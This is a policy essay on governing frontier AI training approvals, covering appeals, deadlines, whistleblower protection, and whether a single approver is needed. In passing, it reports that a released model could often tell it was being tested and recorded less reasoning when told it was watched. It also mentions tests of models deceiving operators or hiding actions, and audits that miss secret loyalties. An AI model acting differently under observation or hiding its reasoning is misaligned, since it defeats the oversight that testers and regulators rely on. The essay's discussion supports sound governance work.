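An AI approving body should publish its decisions on both drafts and final applications, because a record with no refusals could mean either that it approves anything or that it fixes bad applications early. The U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows how much the two counts can differ. The U.S. Department of Justice (2026) reported to Congress that the court's judges approved all 250 final applications for electronic surveillance in 2025 and modified only eight. But the government has to submit a draft at least seven days before the final application, and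 it may revise or withdraw the draft after the court raises questions. The courts' administrative office, which counts drafts, recorded 257 proposals for surveillance or physical searches. The judges granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright. They therefore modified or denied at least part of 39% of the proposals, though the figures don't show how many of the changes were important.

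One-sided review also depends on the applicant's honesty. In 2016 and 2017 the court approved four successive requests to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without hearing from anyone who had a reason to point out their flaws. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in the requests, including leaving out facts that weakened the case for surveillance.

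Congress had already tried to make review less one-sided. Since 2015 the court has been able to appoint outside advocates, and it must do so when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judges find that inappropriate. An advocate appointed only for such questions would probably not have caught the errors about Page, which were factual. An AI law should therefore let advocates challenge the facts too, such as whether a test really shows that a model deceives its operators.

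Either the developer or the public might need an advocate. If the agency refuses a run on secret grounds, the developer can't answer evidence it hasn't seen, but a lawyer with a security clearance could argue on the developer's behalf. That lawyer can't discuss the secret evidence with the developer, though, and so may miss a fact that would disprove it. If the agency and the developer both want the run to go ahead, an advocate could argue against it for the public.

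### The right to see unclassified evidence

A company can also respond directly to some of the case against it. The leading American ruling is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four small American companies in March 2012 to build wind farms in Oregon near a Navy training area. The committee that examines foreign investment reviewed the purchase, and President Obama then ordered Ralls to sell the companies on national security grounds.

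Under the Defense Production Act, courts may not review such an order. The judges heard the case anyway because Ralls was challenging the process that led to the president's decision, not the decision itself (Ropes & Gray, 2014). The court ruled that the government must tell an affected company what it is doing, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply. The same court had earlier given similar rights to groups that the State Department had designated as terrorist organizations (Midpage, *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*).

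The right is limited. The government can keep classified evidence secret, and Morgan Lewis notes that it may also withhold some unclassified material under executive privilege. Ralls could not dispute President Obama's finding that the company was a threat, and the ruling came more than 21 months after his order.

Ralls also owned the wind farms already, whereas most foreign buyers notify the committee before they complete a purchase, according to JD Supra. An AI developer that is denied permission for a run it hasn't started may have no comparable property to lose. Anthropic, whose models were already on sale in June, would have had a stronger claim. Congress could settle the question by writing the right to notice and reasons into the licensing law.

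Written reasons take staff time, and even an unclassified summary can reveal sensitive information. But written reasons also make later abuse harder, because an official who has refused approval over weak security can't easily claim afterwards that the real problem was the test results.

### Time limits, and what silence should mean

A right to be given reasons for a decision is of little use if the agency never decides. A deadline helps prevent indefinite delay, but it may also make officials careless.

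Drug regulation offers the best evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

The FDA also began to rush as deadlines approached. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) compared drug approvals before and after the deadlines took effect. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, the approval rate for those still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen to about a twelfth of that peak. Earlier priority drugs showed no such surge.

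The study also followed 337 drugs after approval. Those that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of later receiving a new "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind, and 6.9 times the odds of leaving the market for safety reasons.

The underlying risks are smaller than these ratios suggest. Carpenter corrected errors in his 2008 study of the same question after FDA staff pointed them out. The corrected version found severe safety problems in 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Other researchers have since questioned how robust the finding is.

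Abolishing formal deadlines might not end the rush. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (2020), Cohen, Gurun and Li found that regulators in several countries issue 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months, although they knew of no year-end quota. Drugs approved just before the end of a year or month, or before a major holiday, also had more reported side effects. The paper suggests a second review for some drugs approved in busy periods. An AI law could require one for any approval issued in the last week before a deadline, and limit the run to a small amount of compute until that review was complete. Hiring more reviewers would also help, and according to Psychiatric Times, the 2008 study favored this over relying on deadlines.

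The law must also settle what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. If the application is approved automatically, an understaffed agency could let a dangerous run proceed without anyone taking responsibility. Automatic refusal would let officials veto a run without giving a reason that anyone could challenge. The FDA neither approves nor rejects a drug automatically when it misses a deadline, but missed deadlines put its fee income at risk. For AI, a missed deadline could send the application straight to an appeal body, with the run on hold until that body decided. No run would then proceed just because the agency was late, and the officials who stalled would no longer decide the case.

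### Appeals to people who understand the evidence

Ordinary judges can check whether an agency followed its rules, but few could tell whether test results show that a model hides its actions. A specialist appeal panel could combine judges with permanent engineers who have the clearance and computing power to rerun the tests. The panel could then identify a refusal that had a well-written explanation but was based on weak evidence.

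The panel would need strict rules on its engineers' past and future employers. It would also be expensive, considering it might hear only a few cases a year.

Outside specialists can be useful even without the final say. The FDA often consults advisory committees of independent experts. A review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reports that the agency's decisions closely match the committees' recommendations, and that when they differ, the agency is usually more cautious. If an AI agency published its advisers' votes, a developer could use them as grounds for an appeal.

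### Reports, expiry dates and delayed publication

Regular statistics are needed alongside appeals, because an appeal can correct one decision but doesn't reveal a pattern across many. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* has to state each year how many applications the judges granted, modified and denied, and how often they appointed an outside advocate. Officials who decide what is secret still control some of what the public sees. The office first published its figures for 2024 with some counts blacked out, and restored them in June 2025 after the executive branch stopped treating them as classified.

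An expiry date gives legislators more leverage than a report does because the power ends unless they vote to keep it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records, lapsed in March 2020. The government then had to use a narrower 1998 law, under which it filed only three applications in 2025. Section 215 continued to apply to some investigations that had already begun, and an AI law would likewise need a rule for runs in progress.

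An approaching expiry date also makes information more useful. Section 702, a law that lets US agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant, was due to expire in April 2026. In March the FBI told Congress that its searches of Americans' data in that collection had risen from 5,518 to 7,413 in about a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026). Legislators therefore had the figure while deciding whether to renew the law. The drawback is that opponents can end a power through deadlock alone, so a power to stop dangerous training might lapse just when the country needed it.

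Secret decisions can be published later. The surveillance court renewed its approval of collection under Section 702 on 18 March 2025, and the decision became public on 12 September, according to ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow almost threefold in those 178 days. An AI agency could announce each decision immediately and publish its reasons after 90 days, unless a judge agreed to a longer delay.

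### Protection for whistleblowers

Reasons, reports and appeals all depend on honest evidence, and an insider may be the only person who knows that someone has falsified it. American law often doesn't require the company to disclose the falsification. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* reports that, as of mid-September 2026, developers had no broad duty to disclose dangerous behaviour that hadn't yet caused concrete harm.

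Congress has not yet passed an AI whistleblower law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors in the U.S. Senate. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Grassley mainly argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourage people from speaking up, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026 he tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and it will lapse on 3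 January if Congress doesn't act.

California's SB 53 already forbids frontier developers from retaliating against "covered employees" who report catastrophic risks, and it lets those employees sue (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). Once an employee shows that the company probably broke this rule, the company must prove it had independent, legitimate reasons for its conduct, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

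Internet freedom advocates argue that legislators weakened the law until it no longer protected whistleblowers effectively, according to KALW's *California's hi-tech whistleblower law falling short* (2026). It covers only employees whose jobs involve assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That could leave out an engineer on another team who notices that a colleague has deleted a worrying test from a safety case.

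Other states have taken smaller steps. Connecticut has adopted whistleblower protections and rules on internal reporting, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for people who work at AI companies, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. A portal can hide a person's name, but it doesn't by itself protect them if their employer works out who complained.

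The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers most civil servants, would separately protect staff at a federal approving body. It doesn't protect people who publish classified information, so an official who knew that a secret refusal was dishonest would have to report it to an inspector general or another authorised recipient. The approving body's leaders should not choose that recipient.

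### A refusal on classified grounds

Suppose a developer called Alder asks the agency for permission to let its current model direct the training of a successor. The agency refuses, a week after approving a similar run by a rival called Birch. It bases the refusal on a classified intelligence report that a foreign spy service has recruited someone with access to Alder's computers, and on an unclassified audit that found Alder's engineers shared passwords.

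Without any safeguards, Alder would learn only that the agency had refused. It could lobby, or offer the agency something in return for approval. The table shows what each safeguard would add.

| Safeguard | Alder could | Congress could | The public could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow standard | Challenge reasons unrelated to technical safety | Check whether officials exceeded their powers | Know what the agency may refuse |
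| Split appointments, staggered terms | Get a decision from people with different sponsors | Question and reject nominees | See who chose each member |
| Equal treatment | Ask why Birch got approval | Compare both files in private | Compare waiting times |
| Written reasons | Show that it has fixed the password problem | Read the classified reasons | Read a short summary |
| Time limit | Go to the appeal panel if the agency stalls | See how often decisions are late | See how often decisions are late |
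| Technical appeal | Have a cleared advocate question the intelligence | See how often the panel disagrees with the agency | Learn who won |
| Reports and expiry dates | Point to a pattern of refusals | Narrow the power or let it lapse | Press representatives to change the law |
| Whistleblower protection | Learn from its own staff about security failures | Hear from officials who think the refusal was political | Learn of abuses that officials hid |
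| Delayed publication | Answer the accusation in public, months later | Compare the reasons with earlier testimony | Judge the decision, months later |

Suppose the panel must decide within 21 days. Alder sends the panel records showing that it replaced the shared passwords in January, and the panel's engineers confirm this from the computer logs. The advocate reads the intelligence report and finds that it is two years old and that the suspected spy has since moved to Birch. The panel could then tell the agency to reconsider both decisions. If the advocate found recent and convincing evidence, the refusal would stand. Alder still wouldn't know everything, but the advocate, whose job is to argue Alder's side, would have seen the file.

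### Speed, secrecy and expertise

Even a fast appeal would hurt Alder. In the illustrative model of delay, 21 days would put Birch about 13% ahead if capability doubled every four months, and about 61% ahead if it doubled every month. Alder wouldn't get that time back even if it won. But a 200-day lawsuit like Anthropic's would do more harm, leaving Alder behind by a factor of three even at the slower pace. The panel could also let Alder prepare data and run small experiments while it waited.

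If anyone could appeal against an approval, a rival or a campaign group might also use appeals to delay every run. Giving only a single public advocate the right to appeal would limit this problem, provided the president didn't choose the advocate.

Every extra person who reads a secret file might leak it, so the panel and the advocates would have to be few and well vetted. Telling Alder about a suspected spy might warn the spy. A judge could let the agency delay its explanation for a few days while investigators acted, but an unlimited delay would recreate the problem of the private letter of June 2026. The panel could compare Alder's evidence with Birch's without showing either company the other's trade secrets.

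The objection that judges would overrule experts is strongest against an ordinary court that decides for itself whether a run is safe. The judges in *Ralls* avoided this by requiring a fair process and leaving the judgement about the threat to the president. But officials can then repeat the same refusal with a better explanation. A panel with its own engineers could review the safety judgement itself, although its engineers might also be wrong.

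A mistaken approval could do far more damage than a mistaken delay, so the panel could have more power to stop runs than to allow them. It could suspend an approved run immediately. If it disagreed with a refusal, it could require the agency to vote again within a week. If the agency refused again, the panel could allow the run only if the evidence plainly didn't support the second refusal.

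## Would it be safer to have no single approver?

An appeal panel can correct an agency's mistakes, but one agency still makes the first decision, so anyone who wants to control frontier AI knows which agency to capture. Congress could instead require several agencies to agree, let developers get a permit from any one of them, or drop permits and punish developers that break general rules.

### Several approvers, or none

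| Arrangement | A dangerous run goes ahead if | A safe run stops if |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | The approver is wrong or captured | The approver is wrong or captured |
| Every approver has a veto | All of them are wrong or captured | Any one refuses or stalls |
| Any one approver suffices | One of them is wrong, captured or lenient | All of them refuse |
| General rules, enforced afterwards | The developer misjudges the danger or accepts the penalty | The developer fears the penalty too much |

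If the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and an independent commission all had to approve each training run, a developer would have to deceive or capture all three to get a dangerous run through. But each could also block a safe run or demand concessions before approving it. If the agencies reviewed the run one after another and each took 60 days, the developer would wait six months. The agencies could also deadlock in good faith. One might require the developer to keep detailed records of everything the model does, while another might forbid those records because spies could steal them.

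If a permit from any one agency were enough, the deadlock would disappear, but developers would apply to the most lenient agency. Even if all three were equally strict, a developer could try each in turn. If each had a 10% chance of missing a particular flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would approve the run would be about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Competition could also make the agencies more lenient over time, since a strict agency would lose applicants, and would also lose money if fees paid for its staff.

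American banking had a system like this. In 2007 Countrywide, then the country's largest mortgage lender, moved its bank to a different federal regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The office depended on fees from the lenders it supervised and had a reputation for leniency. Countrywide came close to collapse within a year. The new regulator wasn't the main cause, because Countrywide had made many of its bad loans before the switch, but Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

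Without an international agreement, approval from any one government is also enough. A developer that is refused in one country can look for another that will allow the run, provided it can get enough chips there.

General rules avoid both deadlock and shopping for permits, because nobody has to approve anything. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that frontier AI laws cover large developers as organisations, rather than particular models or uses. Such a law could require those companies to contain their models, accept audits and report incidents, and could penalise any that didn't.

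It is also safer to divide the authority to enforce rules. Although it is dangerous to let any one of several officials grant permission, it is useful to let any one of them enforce a rule, because a developer that has captured one enforcer still has to worry about the others. After a first look at the FRONTIER Act, the newsletter writer Zvi warned in *AI #179 Part 2* that it would put one Commerce Department official in charge of enforcement and permanently override the states, so nobody else could enforce the law if that official had no interest in doing so.

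Penalties work badly when the possible harm exceeds the company's value, and nobody could enforce them after human extinction. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* points out that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards. Suppose a run has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in damage, an expected harm of $200 billion. A developer worth $2 trillion, roughly the value that Anthropic reportedly hopes for in its stock market listing, has an expected loss of at most $20 billion because it can't lose more than it has. Its shareholders would therefore treat the run as a tenth as dangerous as it is.

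Audits can also bring back the single approver informally. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discussion from September 2026 describes METR as having a "monopoly on trust". If courts, customers and insurers all relied on one evaluator, an unfavorable report could stop a company almost as effectively as a refused permit.

### Resilience instead of permission

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a detailed case against central control. They criticise "nonproliferation", meaning any policy that limits how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it. They argue that such limits are very hard to enforce because many organisations already know how to train capable models, and training keeps getting cheaper. A country that relies on these limits also has little protection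 if someone steals a model's weights or a safety technique fails. And if only a few companies may build advanced models, many products will share the same flaws, and only those companies' researchers will be able to study the models closely.

They also object on principle. They write that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that experts disagree deeply about catastrophic risk from AI.

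Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, which means preventing and limiting damage wherever a dangerous capability comes from. Email filters and browser warnings protect people from fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add that schools, hospitals and power grids need AI to search their systems for weaknesses before attackers do.

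That essay also predicts that restrictions would escalate. Freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so a government that wanted to keep a capability scarce would have to restrict those models, then perhaps paid access to the others, and eventually what researchers may publish. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a Senate bill as first written would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer restrictions like the version that passed, which target wrongdoers rather than everyone who makes a useful tool.

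They acknowledge that open models and greater competition could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one is possible, so they recommend these policies cautiously and want governments to be ready to change course. They also admit that resilience needs many institutions to work together, which the United States does badly after decades of accumulating veto points. They suggest having several regulators, ideally in competition. Competition could work well for investigations, where each regulator gains by finding what the others missed, but it would reward leniency in granting permits.

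Resilience also offers less protection against models that a company uses only in-house. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, and to shut it down and redesign it if it breaks rules. OpenAI paused some training and tightened its security after the Hugging Face break-in, but another unreleased model got onto the internet two months later. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several assumptions behind the Princeton argument, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without first aligning it.

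### Dividing power, or trusting nobody with it

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes a model based on the American constitution, in which the public, the state and companies restrain one another. It adds AI itself as a fourth centre of power because people and institutions increasingly have to adapt to what AI systems decide, though it doesn't claim that these systems are conscious. Voters and protesters can restrain the state, for example, while the state can regulate companies and enforce competition law. Some checks are less welcome, such as regulatory capture, which the paper lists as a way companies can check the state.

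The three researchers accept temporary central control when AI is advancing quickly and competition is driving standards down. They would return authority to a wider group when rules become rigid enough to block useful innovation. Emergency uses of AI by the state would end automatically, and independent boards could revoke permission for them.

The same approach could give the country a single approver of training runs whose authority would lapse after two years unless Congress renewed it. Someone would still have to decide when the emergency began and ended, and others would have a strong motive to gain control over that person. The paper suggests measurable triggers, such as market concentration, but it doesn't test whether governments would give the power back.

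*How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that no person, company or government institution can be relied on to protect people's liberties indefinitely, and that handing control of AI to the government is dangerous. It proposes that developers build respect for liberty into the models themselves. It draws on Edward Snowden, who leaked secrets about US surveillance and supports encrypted messaging because such messaging leaves the state no one to threaten.

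The comparison with encryption has a serious weakness, because a developer can train the next model without the principles it gave the last one, whereas a well-encrypted message stays private even if the company that carried it changes its policy. Outsiders might not notice the change in the model, because audits have done badly at finding secret loyalties. The libertarian argument is therefore a good reason to limit an official's power, but it doesn't settle who decides what the next model will be like.

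### What happens when companies decide alone

If each company's leaders decide for themselves, one approval is still enough, because the least cautious frontier developer can start a dangerous run whatever the others do. If four developers each had an independent 80% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41%.

AI companies' decisions aren't independent, and rivalry probably adds to the risk. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. So one careless company could lead another to weaken its rules.

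Rodriguez also reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra after safety testers told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe. This reflects less well on OpenAI than its pause does. The testers had found that about half the time, the model could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the release, but it didn't need an outside body to accept them.

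Spending commitments make pausing harder. According to Common Dreams, Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade. It cannot cancel about 80% of that, so it would owe the $414 billion even if it had no new model to sell.

This is a strong case for some outside restraint, but a weaker one for giving a single official wide discretion. A fixed waiting period that nobody could waive would also stop companies from undercutting one another, at least within one country.

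### How governments could lose the ability to restrain AI

Some people who don't want a pause today still want governments to be able to order one later. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from AI. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that this ability could disappear before governments decide to use it:

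1. Governments may eventually conclude that frontier development is too dangerous to continue, so the ability to stop it is valuable even if they don't want to use it now.
2. They would need to act before anyone trained a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett includes models that could substantially help to build such a model, or that someone could modify to do so.
3. Stopping training is much easier than stopping use. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models fit into about one terabyte, and no developer can yet prove that it has deleted every copy.
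4. Governments would therefore ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, track new chips and restrict research that would weaken the ban. Each would also have to verify that the others were complying.
5. Many developments could undermine these measures, and some are almost impossible to reverse.
6. Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so governments should start preparing now.

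Barnett lists 15 such developments in four groups.

| What fails | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of chips | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Methods for defeating chip monitoring |
| The compute limit | More efficient algorithms; new kinds of AI, or models that gain ability by running longer | Training spread across many small sites; failed limits on research | |
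| Prevention of dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can spread by itself | | |
| Political support | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; conflict or a more divided world | Company influence; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |

These problems can make one another worse. For instance, losing track of chips matters more if developers can link many small sites into one large training run. A model that automated AI research would speed up the search for better algorithms, and limits on human researchers would then have little effect.

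More efficient algorithms would eventually defeat even a well-run ban. Barnett's paper gives estimates that they reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If those rates continued, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today could fit on a single chip in about eight years at the slowest rate, or a little more than two at the fastest. Barnett therefore wants to restrict research as well as computing, which would intrude on scientists' freedom much more than a training permit would.

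The definition in the second step may be too broad for the rest of the argument. METR attributed most of a roughly twofold speed-up in Anthropic's research to AI, so some existing models might already count as substantial help in building a dangerous one. Barnett, however, assumes that current systems are not catastrophically dangerous and that people could keep using them.

The plan also needs cooperation between rivals. Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* doubts that a treaty would work, because four countries beyond the five recognised nuclear powers have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. But four in more than half a century could also count as success. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections despite deep distrust. Neither the United States nor China seems close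 to accepting this for AI, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.

### Does keeping that ability require a standing approver?

Barnett's immediate recommendations don't require a single approver. Governments would locate stockpiles of chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop monitoring technology and make companies report what their models can do. Inspectors could do this without the authority to refuse a run. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and Fist and colleagues support some of these measures. So people can agree on collecting information while disagreeing about permits.

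Some of the preparations would nevertheless create new chokepoints. Barnett suggests chips that work only if they can securely prove where they are. Whoever controlled that check might be able to switch off a developer's computers. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers, who would instead rent computing power from large data centres. That would make chips easier to track, but it would give more power to a few cloud companies, which is the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor fear.

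A ban on large training runs would need less discretion than a permit system, because nobody could approve an exception for a friend. But Barnett would allow small runs and some with narrow, safe purposes, so someone would have to decide which runs qualified. To keep up with better algorithms, Congress could lower the limit by a fixed proportion each year, but it might choose the wrong proportion. It could instead let an official adjust the limit, but that would bring back much of the approver's power.

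Another proposal would build the ban into hardware. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by members of the research group behind the proposal, describes ending production of chips that can train frontier models and instead making chips that can only run existing ones. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the world's most advanced chip-printing machines, so governments would have relatively few factories and suppliers to control. Training a model well beyond today's frontier would then require secretly running hundreds of thousands of older chips for months or years.

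This would remove the routine decision about who may train the next model, perhaps for ten years, but some approvers would remain. The new chips might run only approved models, and the proposal allows internationally governed research sites to keep chips capable of training. Someone would have to approve the models and decide who could use the sites. Governments could therefore preserve the ability to stop AI development without a standing approver, but they would probably need one to stop it for long.

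### The facts in dispute

People who disagree about approvers often disagree about how much damage one bad run could do. If the worst likely result resembled a serious cyberattack, governments could learn from it and tighten the rules. If it were irreversible, they would need to stop the run beforehand. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. They compare it with an asteroid that had about a 2% chance of hitting Earth, according to estimates in early 2025, until further measurements settled the question. Those measurements didn't bring the asteroid any closer, but the most direct way to find out what a new model can do is to train it.

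They also reject multiplying each possible harm by its probability and comparing the totals. There are no similar past events or reliable models from which to estimate the probabilities, and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if their assumptions are wrong. Both sides have difficulty meeting that test, because a licensing agency could do great harm if the danger is small, and so could having no agency if the danger is large.

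Another disagreement is about how fast capabilities spread. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the short lag between closed and open models that restrictions delay this spread by only a few months, which governments should use to prepare. Barnett also expects restrictions to weaken over time, but concludes that governments must prevent the most dangerous models from being built. The lag measures only how quickly others catch up with a model that someone has already built, so it doesn't settle the disagreement. If the leading developers stopped, their followers might advance more slowly, since they would have fewer new methods to copy.

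Both sides also have to judge how far they trust governments. The secret letter of June 2026 and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic are good evidence that American officials will use broad powers against a particular company with little explanation. They are weaker evidence about how officials would enforce a fixed rule that applies to everyone, since such a rule would leave them less to decide. Someone who distrusts both officials and chief executives could reasonably support compulsory reporting, several independent enforcers and a uniform waiting period, but oppose an agency that chooses which runs may proceed. That would be a poor compromise if a single run could cause irreversible harm, because a developer could still start that run once the waiting period ended.
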